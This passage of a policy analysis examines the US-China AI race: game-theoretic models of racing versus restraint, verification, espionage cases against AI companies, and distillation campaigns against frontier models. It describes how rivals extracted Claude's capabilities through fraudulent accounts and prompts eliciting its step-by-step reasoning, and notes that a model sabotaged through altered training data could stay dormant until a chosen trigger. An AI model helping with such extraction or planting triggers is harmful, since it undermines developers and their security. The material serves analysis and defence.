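This matters most for the risk of war. In *The Manhattan Trap*, a rival attacks because superintelligence threatens to disarm it. Rendall and colleagues describe several routes to war that need only military AI and mistaken beliefs. Faster weapons would leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A nuclear state that was falling behind might hand launch decisions to machines, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. A government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised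 its forces. And because AI is hard to measure, both sides might expect to win. Someone who shares Fearon's confidence in nuclear deterrence can reject *The Manhattan Trap*'s account of a preventive attack and still worry about these other routes.

The United States might also create the competitor it fears. If China is not yet racing to superintelligence, American talk of a race could persuade it to start, and the United States would not be guaranteed to win. Rendall and colleagues also worry about the "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious of many developers decides the outcome for everyone. They cite a 2020 study that counted 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Supporters of restraint face this problem too, because an agreement between Washington and Beijing would not by itself bind other developers.

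### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

A supporter of racing could accept all these dangers and still call the race unavoidable, arguing that each country does better by racing whatever the other does. Game theorists call this situation a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China are instead in a trust dilemma, in which both sides like mutual restraint best but will race if they expect the other to race. The two dilemmas differ in how each country ranks two of the outcomes, as these illustrative payoffs show.

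| Outcome for one country | Trust dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races alone | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back while the other races | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the chance that the other country holds back. In the trust dilemma, a country that holds back has an expected payoff of 4p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + 3p. If it races, its expected payoff is 3p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + p. Holding back is at least as good as racing when 1 + 3p ≥ 2 + p, which means p is at least one half. A country that thinks the other is more likely than not to hold back should therefore hold back too.

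Swapping the 4 and the 3 makes holding back worth 3p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 2p, and racing worth 4p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 2p. Racing is now better by one point whatever p is. Trust would not change this, because even a country certain that the other would hold back would gain by racing. Only a change in the payoffs, such as a heavy penalty for racing, could make restraint worthwhile.

The dispute is therefore about whether winning alone is worth the risks. A government that expects to win safely will prefer racing alone to mutual restraint. The three barriers are reasons to value winning less, since a government may expect victory to bring an attack, an uncontrollable AI or the end of its own constitution.

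The size of the gap also affects how much a country needs to trust its rival before holding back makes sense. Katzke and Futerman use payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back while the other races. (Their table appears to swap the 2 and the 0, but their text makes the order clear.) With these numbers, holding back is the better choice if the chance that the other side will also hold back is greater than one in nine.

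They also explain why a rational state might knowingly risk catastrophe. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers those two outcomes equally bad will go ahead, since 10 per cent is the lower risk. It would hold back if an agreement could reduce the chance of China building superintelligence to below 10 per cent, or if the added risks of war and a coup at home raised the risk of going ahead above 20 per cent.

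### How bad a catastrophe would have to be

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when each kind of game applies. In their model, two states each choose between pausing, which makes superintelligence completely safe, and racing, which improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins. They base that figure loosely on surveys of experts. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe costs both states an amount C. If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when

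C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and P is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. B measures how much racing helps, and it shrinks as the contest becomes less predictable. For two evenly matched states (P = 0.5) in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1), with B at 1.5, the value in one of the paper's main cases, the threshold is about 1.6. If a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. A second formula gives the threshold above which a state should pause even if its rival races, which is about 8.9 in this case. Between those two figures the states are in a trust dilemma. If the winner's advantage is only 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9, so restraint becomes easier when losing is less bad.

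Someone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction will probably put the harm well above 1.6. The model also leaves out war and the concentration of power at home, which would make winning alone even less attractive. But the result changes when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader has an 88 per cent chance of winning and a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The leader should then pause whatever its rival does, while the trailing state should race, because cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "subversion". It is a problem for Katzke and Futerman's argument, which gives both players the same payoffs, because the United States is ahead and China would be the one with a reason to cheat. An agreement might have to offer the trailing state something in return for staying behind.

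Two of the paper's authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. But researchers at RAND have also found that the game can change with the risks. Root (2026) found in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that adding cumulative dangers, such as misuse and misalignment, to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. According to Roussel and colleagues, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, covers both kinds of game in one model, which includes the returns a state earns before AGI arrives and its beliefs about costs and timing. No such model can measure how large the dangers are.

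### Whether each side could check on the other

In a trust dilemma, inspectors only need to make each side confident enough that the other is holding back, even if they miss some violations. Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of a race are so great that modest confidence would be enough. They draw on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control often fails because inspections thorough enough to settle doubts about cheating also reveal secrets that an enemy could use. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that this tradeoff is mildest when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology is not deeply integrated into the economy and the armed forces. Katzke and Futerman believe a superintelligence project would meet both conditions, because it would need the very largest data centres and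 no country yet depends on superintelligence for anything.

Vaynman and Volpe themselves are much more pessimistic about AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, they place it in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses look almost the same and both are deeply embedded. They are discussing AI in general, whereas Katzke and Futerman want to restrict only the most advanced projects. But the frontier companies hope to reach superintelligence by improving the same general-purpose models that they sell to the public, so inspectors would have trouble telling ordinary business from the forbidden project.

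Verification may also become harder over time. Katzke and Futerman concede that this would happen if developers could spread training across many sites or needed much less compute. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Hendrycks and colleagues call a moratorium without verification "toothless", because each side would fear that the other was working in secret and would carry on. They add that militaries want some of the abilities, such as hacking, that are meant to trigger a pause.

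The harm from weak verification depends on the payoffs. If, after inspections, a government still sees only a 40 per cent chance that its rival is holding back, it should race when the payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1, even though both countries would prefer mutual restraint. With Katzke and Futerman's payoffs of 10, 2, 1 and 0, it should hold back. A government that expects a solitary win to be a disaster can therefore tolerate much more doubt about its rival's good faith than one that thinks such a win would be nearly as good as mutual restraint.

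## What a rival could steal or sabotage, and what has been taken

The arguments for and against racing both depend on how much a rival can steal. Aschenbrenner's plan to spend part of a lead on safety fails if China can copy the leading model, while Katzke and Futerman think a rival that cannot steal has more reason to attack. In her April 2026 testimony, Toner divides a frontier company's secrets into models, algorithmic insights, training data and hardware designs, and lists a known theft of each kind except models.

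### Model weights

A company keeps its model's weights on its own systems and on those of its cloud providers. Weights are in one way easier to guard than an idea, because hardly anyone needs to move the whole file elsewhere and a transfer of several terabytes is large enough to notice. But a company with millions of customers has to run many copies of its model at once, and some of its staff need access to improve it. Feith argues that the defences must therefore also cover data centres, cloud providers, contractors and other partners.

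As of early December 2026, no company or government had publicly confirmed a theft of a frontier AI company's model weights. Feith opens his testimony with an imagined crisis over Taiwan in which China's army uses a model stolen from an American AI company, and he says that parts of each of his scenarios have already happened. But his examples of losses from AI companies are an engineer who took documents from Google and the distillation of American models, and nobody obtained a model's weights in either case.

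### Algorithmic insights

Algorithmic insights are found in internal documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. They are probably the hardest of the four to guard, because researchers must share them to work together, and an insight that fits in a sentence or two would get past any limit on the size of outgoing files. When researchers change employers, it can be difficult to distinguish their general experience from trade secrets.

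In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and stole confidential information about how the company develops its technology. The New York Times reported the intrusion in July 2024. Toner, who cites that report, does not identify the attacker or any use of the information.

### Training data

A rival can collect much of the text in a training dataset from the open internet. Frontier companies buy much of the more valuable material, such as hand-written examples and ratings, from outside suppliers. Its security therefore depends partly on firms they don't control, and a break-in at one supplier can expose the data of several frontier companies.

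This happened in early April 2026 at Mercor, a major supplier of training data to leading American AI companies. Hackers took four terabytes of data, and Toner thinks much of it could probably help train advanced models. She estimates that the weights of a leading model are about the same size, which suggests that file size alone is weak protection against theft. However, a frontier company may watch its outgoing traffic more closely than a supplier does. A rival can also recreate some training data through distillation, without breaking in.

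### Hardware designs and the Ding case

AI chip designs belong to chip companies such as Nvidia and to Google, which designs its own, called TPUs. The designs are as easy to copy as any other documents, but they are of little use without an advanced chip factory. Feith also counts the factories and their suppliers as targets, including TSMC and ASML, a Dutch company that makes chipmaking machines. He warns that a country that cannot buy the technology will look for the people and manufacturing knowledge behind it.

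The best-documented theft from an American AI company is mostly of this kind. Linwei (Leon) Ding was a software engineer at Google, and Toner says much of what he took concerned its TPUs. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) summarises the evidence at his trial. Between May 2022 and April 2023, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal Google cloud account. While still at Google, he negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own AI company. According to prosecutors, he told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

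The authorities arrested Ding in March 2024, and in January 2026 a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Economic espionage, unlike theft of trade secrets, requires an intent to benefit a foreign government. To show that intent, prosecutors pointed out that Ding's presentations to investors had stressed China's national policies on AI. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's government, writing that he planned to help China obtain internationally competitive computing power.

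On 20 August 2026 the judge threw out part of Ding's conviction, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He acquitted Ding of espionage but upheld the conviction for stealing trade secrets, according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. He described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government. Ding is appealing against the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

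In October the State Department nevertheless imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities linked to Ding. They include his company Zhisuan and MiraclePlus, a firm that invests in Chinese startups. A law that took effect in 2023 requires such sanctions against foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant thefts of American trade secrets. No court has found that the five entities took part in the theft.

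After the August ruling, the case is weaker evidence of Chinese state espionage than it looked in January, but it is still strong evidence that an insider can take a great deal. The uploads went on for almost a year at one of the world's most experienced technology companies, and by the judge's description the culprit was not well organised. Feith calls the case "a warning, not merely a successful prosecution" and asks what the government and industry have changed because of it.

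### What former officials told Congress

On 21 July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee held a hearing on threats to the United States 25 years after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials urged the intelligence agencies to do more to protect AI companies. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at "frontier model companies". He argued that counterintelligence (detecting and stopping foreign spies) had to change because the government is no longer the only holder of the most important secrets.

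H.R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that work to track China's efforts to place spies and researchers in American firms had fallen far behind because the fight against terrorism drew resources away from it after 2001. Seth Jones, a former official at US Special Operations Command, said that many individual states are poorly equipped to follow Chinese spying. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, expected AI to change how agencies detect human spies. He also criticised the Trump administration for easing limits on chip exports to China, arguing that chip production in democratic countries gives the United States a large advantage in AI that it should use fully.

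These were informed judgements about a threat and weak defences. Defense One's report describes no new theft from an AI company, but it does point to a gap in policy. Recent executive orders gave the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific tasks in protecting quantum research. The White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI models, but it has not set up a comparable counterintelligence framework for AI.

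At a separate hearing, Feith told the same committee that the US government has no systematic way of noticing when a startup becomes worth spying on. Officials may find out only when the company wins a defence contract or discovers a break-in, while Chinese intelligence is already looking for such companies.

### The espionage cases of autumn 2026

In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025, over a recorder hidden in an executive conference room. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found the device on about 30 September, concealed in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. OpenAI concluded that someone had put it there about two days earlier. Meetings in the room often covered unpublished research,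 product plans and the company's dealings with the government, and Alfozan had no authority to attend them.

OpenAI then put a camera in the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that, according to the FBI, the camera filmed Alfozan entering and checking behind the television. Agents arrested him on 9 October. OpenAI fired him and said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or copied out model weights, source code or customer data. If the accusation is true, the recorder was most likely to pick up algorithmic insights and business plans, because people discuss those aloud.

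Prosecutors accuse Alfozan of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations, a narrower charge than the word "espionage" suggests. They do not explain in the complaint what he might have wanted to do with the recordings. In November they also alleged that he had uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential files, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 in *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

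Prosecutors have also tried to link him to the Saudi state. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports their claim that the Saudi government had booked him and his family one-way flights to Riyadh, leaving three days after his arrest. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay his bail, whatever the amount, an offer the judge called "problematic".

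Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk, but on 24 November allowed his release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor, saying, "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now." The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan stole trade secrets or acted as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors answered that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), which relays a report by CNBC.

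At the time of the arrest, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case underscored "why winning the global super intelligence race is a national security prerogative". The case, which involved a recorder in a conference room, is at least as good a reason to improve security as to move faster.

A second prosecution concerns spying on employees outside the office. Martin (2026) reported in *Russian charged with spying on Palantir employees for Moscow* that in November the United States charged Igor Andreevich D'iu, a Russian, with stalking, identity document fraud and acting as an agent of Moscow. The indictment does not name the company, but Martin understands it to be Palantir, whose software Ukraine uses in its war with Russia. Prosecutors say that D'iu compiled dossiers on employees and their families, and that one woman who was followed for nearly 30 miles sought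 help from a police patrol car. The Department of Justice also released photographs that D'iu took of laptop screens at cafés near Palantir's offices. The charges have not yet been proved in court. Palantir does not build frontier models, but employees of companies that do could be followed and photographed in the same way.

Spies may also apply for jobs. In a securities filing before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic said that people "seeking employment under false identities" had already targeted it and that it expected more. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filing also warns of foreign states and competitors putting pressure on employees after they join. Anthropic has a legal duty to warn investors of risks, so the statement is more than publicity, but the quoted passage does not include how many false applicants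 there were or who sent them.

### Sabotage

Limits on outgoing data might stop someone from copying a model's weights, but they would not stop a saboteur from changing a training file to make the system fail or misbehave. The owner might not recognise the attack, since training runs also go wrong by accident and a finished model can behave normally until it meets the situation the saboteur chose.

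Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to use such tampering against a rival's project. Suppliers make training data easier to steal and could also make it easier to corrupt, because an intruder who can change one supplier's files might affect several companies' models. There is no public evidence that the hackers who breached Mercor corrupted its data, or that any state has successfully tampered with a frontier model.

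A rival could also gain access through the data centres' buildings and power supply. Feith lists foreign-made parts throughout AI data centres, including batteries, inverters (which convert electric current from one form to another), network equipment and control systems connected to the cloud. A supplier's nationality doesn't reliably indicate the danger. Foxconn, for example, is a Taiwanese company that assembles AI servers and is an important partner of American firms, but it also has large operations in China.

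Feith cites the grid disturbance of 22 July 2026 as a demonstration of what an attacker could try to cause through compromised power equipment, though it began with a transmission fault and "was not a cyberattack". A large AI campus draws between 300 megawatts and a gigawatt, by his figures, so an attacker would have to control the load of roughly four to 13 such campuses at once to move the same 3,800 megawatts. That would be difficult, but it becomes easier as campuses grow or if many of them use the same vulnerable part.

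Feith also offers evidence that manufacturers can control equipment from afar. In 2024, during a commercial dispute, the Chinese inverter maker Deye remotely disabled equipment customers had installed abroad. The same year, President Biden ordered the Chinese owners of a cryptocurrency mine to sell their site, which was within a mile of a Wyoming air force base that forms part of the nuclear deterrent. In that case, the government said it was concerned that foreign equipment could help with surveillance or espionage.

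The research firm Strider has found more than 2,700 Chinese papers on weaknesses in power grids, and considers hundreds of them highly relevant to a possible attack on the American grid. The number of papers is limited evidence of intent, because engineers also study weaknesses in order to repair them. Together, Feith's examples make sabotage through foreign parts plausible, but in none of them did anyone use such parts to attack an American data centre.

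### What the public record cannot show

A theft becomes public only if someone notices and reports it. A company may keep quiet to protect its reputation, and an intelligence agency may do so to avoid revealing how it found out. To bring a criminal case, prosecutors also need a defendant they can arrest and evidence they are willing to show in court. The people who are caught and charged are therefore probably less careful than the average spy, and the public record omits hackers in Beijing or Moscow who left no trace.

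The absence of a confirmed theft of weights is only modestly reassuring. Suppose someone initially thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a foreign state has copied a frontier model, and a 20 per cent chance that such a theft would have become public. The lack of any report should lower their estimate only to about 26 per cent. If the chance of a theft becoming public were 80 per cent, the estimate should fall to about 8 per cent. The lack of reports is therefore more reassuring the better companies are at detecting intruders and the more willing they are to disclose intrusions.

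Secrecy can also make the problem look worse than it is, because officials can blame almost anything on hidden spies. In both the Ding and Alfozan cases, the alleged link to a foreign government has been the weakest part. China's rapid progress isn't proof of theft either. Toner told the Senate that Chinese AI scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to make policy as if their advances came only from theft.

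### Suspicion of people of Chinese descent

When spies are hard to identify, suspicion can fall on everyone who shares their supposed background. *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (Magnier, 2026) describes a House Select Committee on China hearing on 25 June 2026 where this danger came up. David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the committee that China combined hacking and human spies with academic collaboration and commercial investment in a campaign to steal technology. Other witnesses and some lawmakers agreed that the United States must check Chinese espionage, but warned that broad measures against students, researchers and property owners of Chinese descent would make the country less secure. John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice, called for narrowly targeted measures instead.

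American AI depends heavily on people from abroad. At an earlier hearing, recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), Representative Hank Johnson cited a study that found immigrants had founded or cofounded 28 of the top 43 American AI companies. International students made up 70 per cent of full-time graduate students in fields related to AI. If general suspicion drove them away, the United States could lose more in talent than it saved in secrets, and some of that talent would go to its rivals.

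Ancestry is also a poor way to find spies. Of the three men American prosecutors charged in the Google, OpenAI and Palantir cases, one is Chinese, one Saudi and one Russian. Specific ties abroad can still matter, because a government can threaten an employee's relatives or offer money, and a company would be careless to ignore this. Feith himself advises looking at privileged access, conduct, undisclosed affiliations and unusual activity, while protecting civil liberties. By those criteria, Ding's secret negotiations with a Chinese startup and his uploads of confidential files would have been grounds for suspicion whatever his nationality.

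## Copying models through distillation

A rival that cannot break into an AI company can still sign up as a customer, send the company's model a very large number of prompts, and use the answers to train its own model. In 2026 American companies and officials accused several of China's best-known AI firms of doing this through tens of thousands of fake accounts. The evidence that the copying happened is much stronger than the evidence of how much it helped those firms.

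### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the student, learns from the answers of another, called the teacher. According to Toner, Google researchers developed the method in 2015 for image and speech recognition, so that a small, cheap model could do nearly as much as a large one. Developers of language models now often use it to produce training data.

Suppose a firm wants its model to get better at repairing software. It sends thousands of varied repair tasks to the teacher model and keeps only the good answers. It then trains its own model, the student, on those answers, adjusting the student's weights so that similar answers become more likely. With enough examples, the student also improves at repairs it has never seen.

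The teacher's reasoning can be more useful to the student than its final answer, because the student can learn the method from the intermediate steps. Companies may therefore hide or summarise the reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against set criteria. Such grades are useful for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

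A developer that distills a model gets only the abilities that its prompts draw out, whereas a thief who takes the weights gets all of them. The developer also still needs engineers, compute and a capable model to train. Toner told the Senate that developers cannot steal a whole model through distillation, though it can let them speed up or skip some stages of building their own.

Much distillation is uncontroversial. Google distils its fast Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. Academics distil commercial models for research, and companies mostly accept this if nobody uses the result to compete with them. If a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can download the model, so nobody needs to imitate it. The American companies object to rivals that buy access under false identities and use it to train competing products. Toner calls this a breach of contract and adds that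 recreating a competitor's training data might also count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means.

### What the companies found

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each reported distillation attacks in early 2026. Google cited one involving 100,000 queries to Gemini, according to Lawfare. Anthropic gave the most detail, accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax on 23 February of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

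Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the firms went through resellers that run large networks of accounts and replace any account Anthropic bans. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' prompts with those of unrelated customers. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses and data attached to the requests. Some of that data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

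Later counts were much higher. In June, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reported on a letter in which Anthropic accused Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers further campaigns by seven Chinese labs since February. Alibaba's was the largest Anthropic had measured, peaking at nearly 3 million exchanges a day. The DeepSeek figure for July comes from 金融界's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's report.

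| Firm | Period | Exchanges with Claude, by Anthropic's count |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Reported February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | Reported February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | Reported February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July 2026 | Over 23 million |
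| DeepSeek | 14 days in July 2026 | Over 12.1 million |

The two Alibaba periods overlap, so nobody should add those figures together. Some of the rise since February may also reflect better detection.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers. Moonshot's customers thought they were using its Kimi model but received Claude's answers, and Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges to train its models. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. This forwarding exposed sensitive Chinese and Russian information to Anthropic, an American company. One Moonshot user, who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese army, unknowingly sent Claude surveillance-camera records of a single person in Chengdu. DeepSeek forwarded requests from someone working with the data of a Russian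 agency linked to the defence ministry.

### What the US government alleges

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the White House planned to share information about such attempts with American companies and help them coordinate. The White House was also exploring ways to hold the foreign firms accountable. Lawfare doubted that this would frighten China's AI labs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*, Anthropic later complained that Alibaba had defied the memo, although by Anthropic's dates the campaign began the day before the memo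 was issued.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published the fullest official account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), on 8 September. The NSA is the main American electronic intelligence agency, and CISA is the civilian cybersecurity agency. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They also call DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data obtained by distillation.

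The agencies say the firms did this "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes the alleged practice as one that China's leaders tacitly encourage but do not direct.

Some details in the advisory do not fit together. The agencies list the American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates to V3, but not for the original R1. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published for anyone to use. These problems cast little doubt on the evidence about fake accounts, but they are a reason for caution about the agencies' claims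 about which American models were used to train particular Chinese ones.

### The replies from China

The firms have said little. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusation, and Alibaba had no comment on the letter about its campaign. After the September advisory, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately reply to questions, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

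One Moonshot employee did respond in July, when Kratsios accused the company of using Anthropic's Claude Fable to develop its Kimi K3 model. 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* quotes Randy Xia's sarcastic reply that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so Moonshot must have set a world record by researching, distilling, training and releasing a frontier model in 15 days. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, about five weeks before K3. Five weeks is probably too short to build a frontier model from scratch, but it could be enough to add distilled examples to one already in training. Anthropic's September report mentions one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos class of models, which is consistent with Kratsios's accusation but does not show how much K3 gained.

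The Chinese embassy dismissed the April memo as "pure slander", PC Gamer reported. In September the Foreign Ministry credited China's AI progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the Commerce Ministry's spokesperson calls the accusations groundless but does not deny that Chinese firms distil American models. The spokesperson describes distillation as a neutral, common technique, says some American companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatens countermeasures if Washington uses the issue to suppress Chinese firms.

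The comparison with American companies is only partly fair because, as the ministry itself stresses, China's open-source models are available to foreign companies, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese firms from using Claude. The ministry's charge of double standards is stronger on copyright. CyberScoop notes that artists, authors and media organisations are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission, and Fortune (2026) contrasts Anthropic's February complaint with the company's own $1.5 billion copyright settlement. These disputes weaken the companies' moral case, but a copied ability has the same military use however the original developer trained its model.

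### How much distillation explains

The agencies describe distillation as "the critical core" of these firms' AI development, rather than a supplement to it. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale shows that the firms valued the data, but not how much of their models' ability came from it.

Toner reached a more modest conclusion in April, before the advisory and the reports about Alibaba. She thought distillation clearly gave Chinese developers a boost but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow American companies so quickly. Several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were at least as important, and public information could not show how much distillation contributed. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers made a similar objection in July. They pointed to the lack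 of evidence that Moonshot had distilled K3, and some highlighted the model's technical innovations.

The volume of data cannot settle the question either. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges yielded 1,000 words, the total would be about 150 billion words, or 3 per cent of a five-trillion-word training set. At the same length, the 16 million exchanges reported in February would be about 0.3 per cent. But a small amount of data can matter a lot if it teaches valuable skills such as coding, for which good examples are scarce.

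A fairer test would train the same model with and without the distilled examples. Anthropic reports significant gains in its own distillation research, using fewer exchanges than the Chinese firms collected. This makes it likely that the firms benefited, but not that distillation helped them more than their own research did. Anthropic also competes with these firms and uses the finding to defend export controls. It argues that China's progress depends "in significant part" on American models and so does not prove that limits on chips have failed. It adds that large-scale distillation also needs advanced chips.

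Some of the benefit came from using the models for engineering work and did not depend on training on their answers. The agencies say that MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write and check its own software. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help build the systems it uses to develop its models.

If distillation is the core of these firms' strategy, effective defences should set them back sharply. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) notes Kratsios's argument that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as methods to stop distillation improve. If Toner is right, the same defences would slow Chinese firms, but they would keep advancing. The forecast of a nine-month Chinese lag doesn't show which view is right, because it depends on chip controls as well as the crackdown on distillation.

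### Defences and honest customers

The agencies recommend three defences, the first of which is detection. A single distillation prompt can look harmless, so companies have to look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of variations on one request. The agencies also suggest watching for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and for subscriptions with unusually heavy traffic.

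Toner warns that many measures against distillation would probably also flag legitimate users. A startup testing a new product, for example, may open an account and send an enormous number of similar prompts on its first day. Suppose a company has ten million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90 per cent of those while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and nearly 100,000 honest customers, so about four in five flagged accounts would be innocent. Anthropic has also tightened identity checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups because distillers often exploited those routes, and these checks also burden honest students and small companies.

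The second defence is to subtly alter the answers that suspected distillers receive, to make them worse training data. A distiller may waste compute on the altered answers before noticing. But an honest customer flagged by mistake could also get worse answers without knowing why, and might build a product on them. The agencies report that some Chinese firms already check the quality of the data they collect to detect such countermeasures, so a careful distiller might notice the change before an ordinary customer did.

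The third defence is for model companies, cloud providers and resellers to share what they know about suspicious accounts. A campaign that spreads its requests across several providers may look small to each of them until they combine their information. Sharing does not degrade anyone's answers, but it lets more companies see information about customers. Toner favours sharing intelligence and monitoring for misuse because they also help against other threats, such as hackers who use AI to plan attacks. She worries that a narrow focus on distillation would divert effort from protecting companies against intruders and disloyal staff.

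None of these defences is complete. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another. Some resellers also secretly save conversations between ordinary users and American models, then sell them. A firm that buys these transcripts can train on them without sending the American company any prompts.

### Selling access during a race

A company that sells its best model earns money to build the next one, but it also lets rivals learn from what it sells. MiniMax's switch within 24 hours showed that a rival can start collecting data almost as soon as a new model goes on sale. Faster releases can therefore let competitors distill better models sooner. A rival that also does good research of its own could use distillation to catch up and then go further. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that "the Chinese distill our models and they can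 never get ahead of us" would be true of a firm that only copied.

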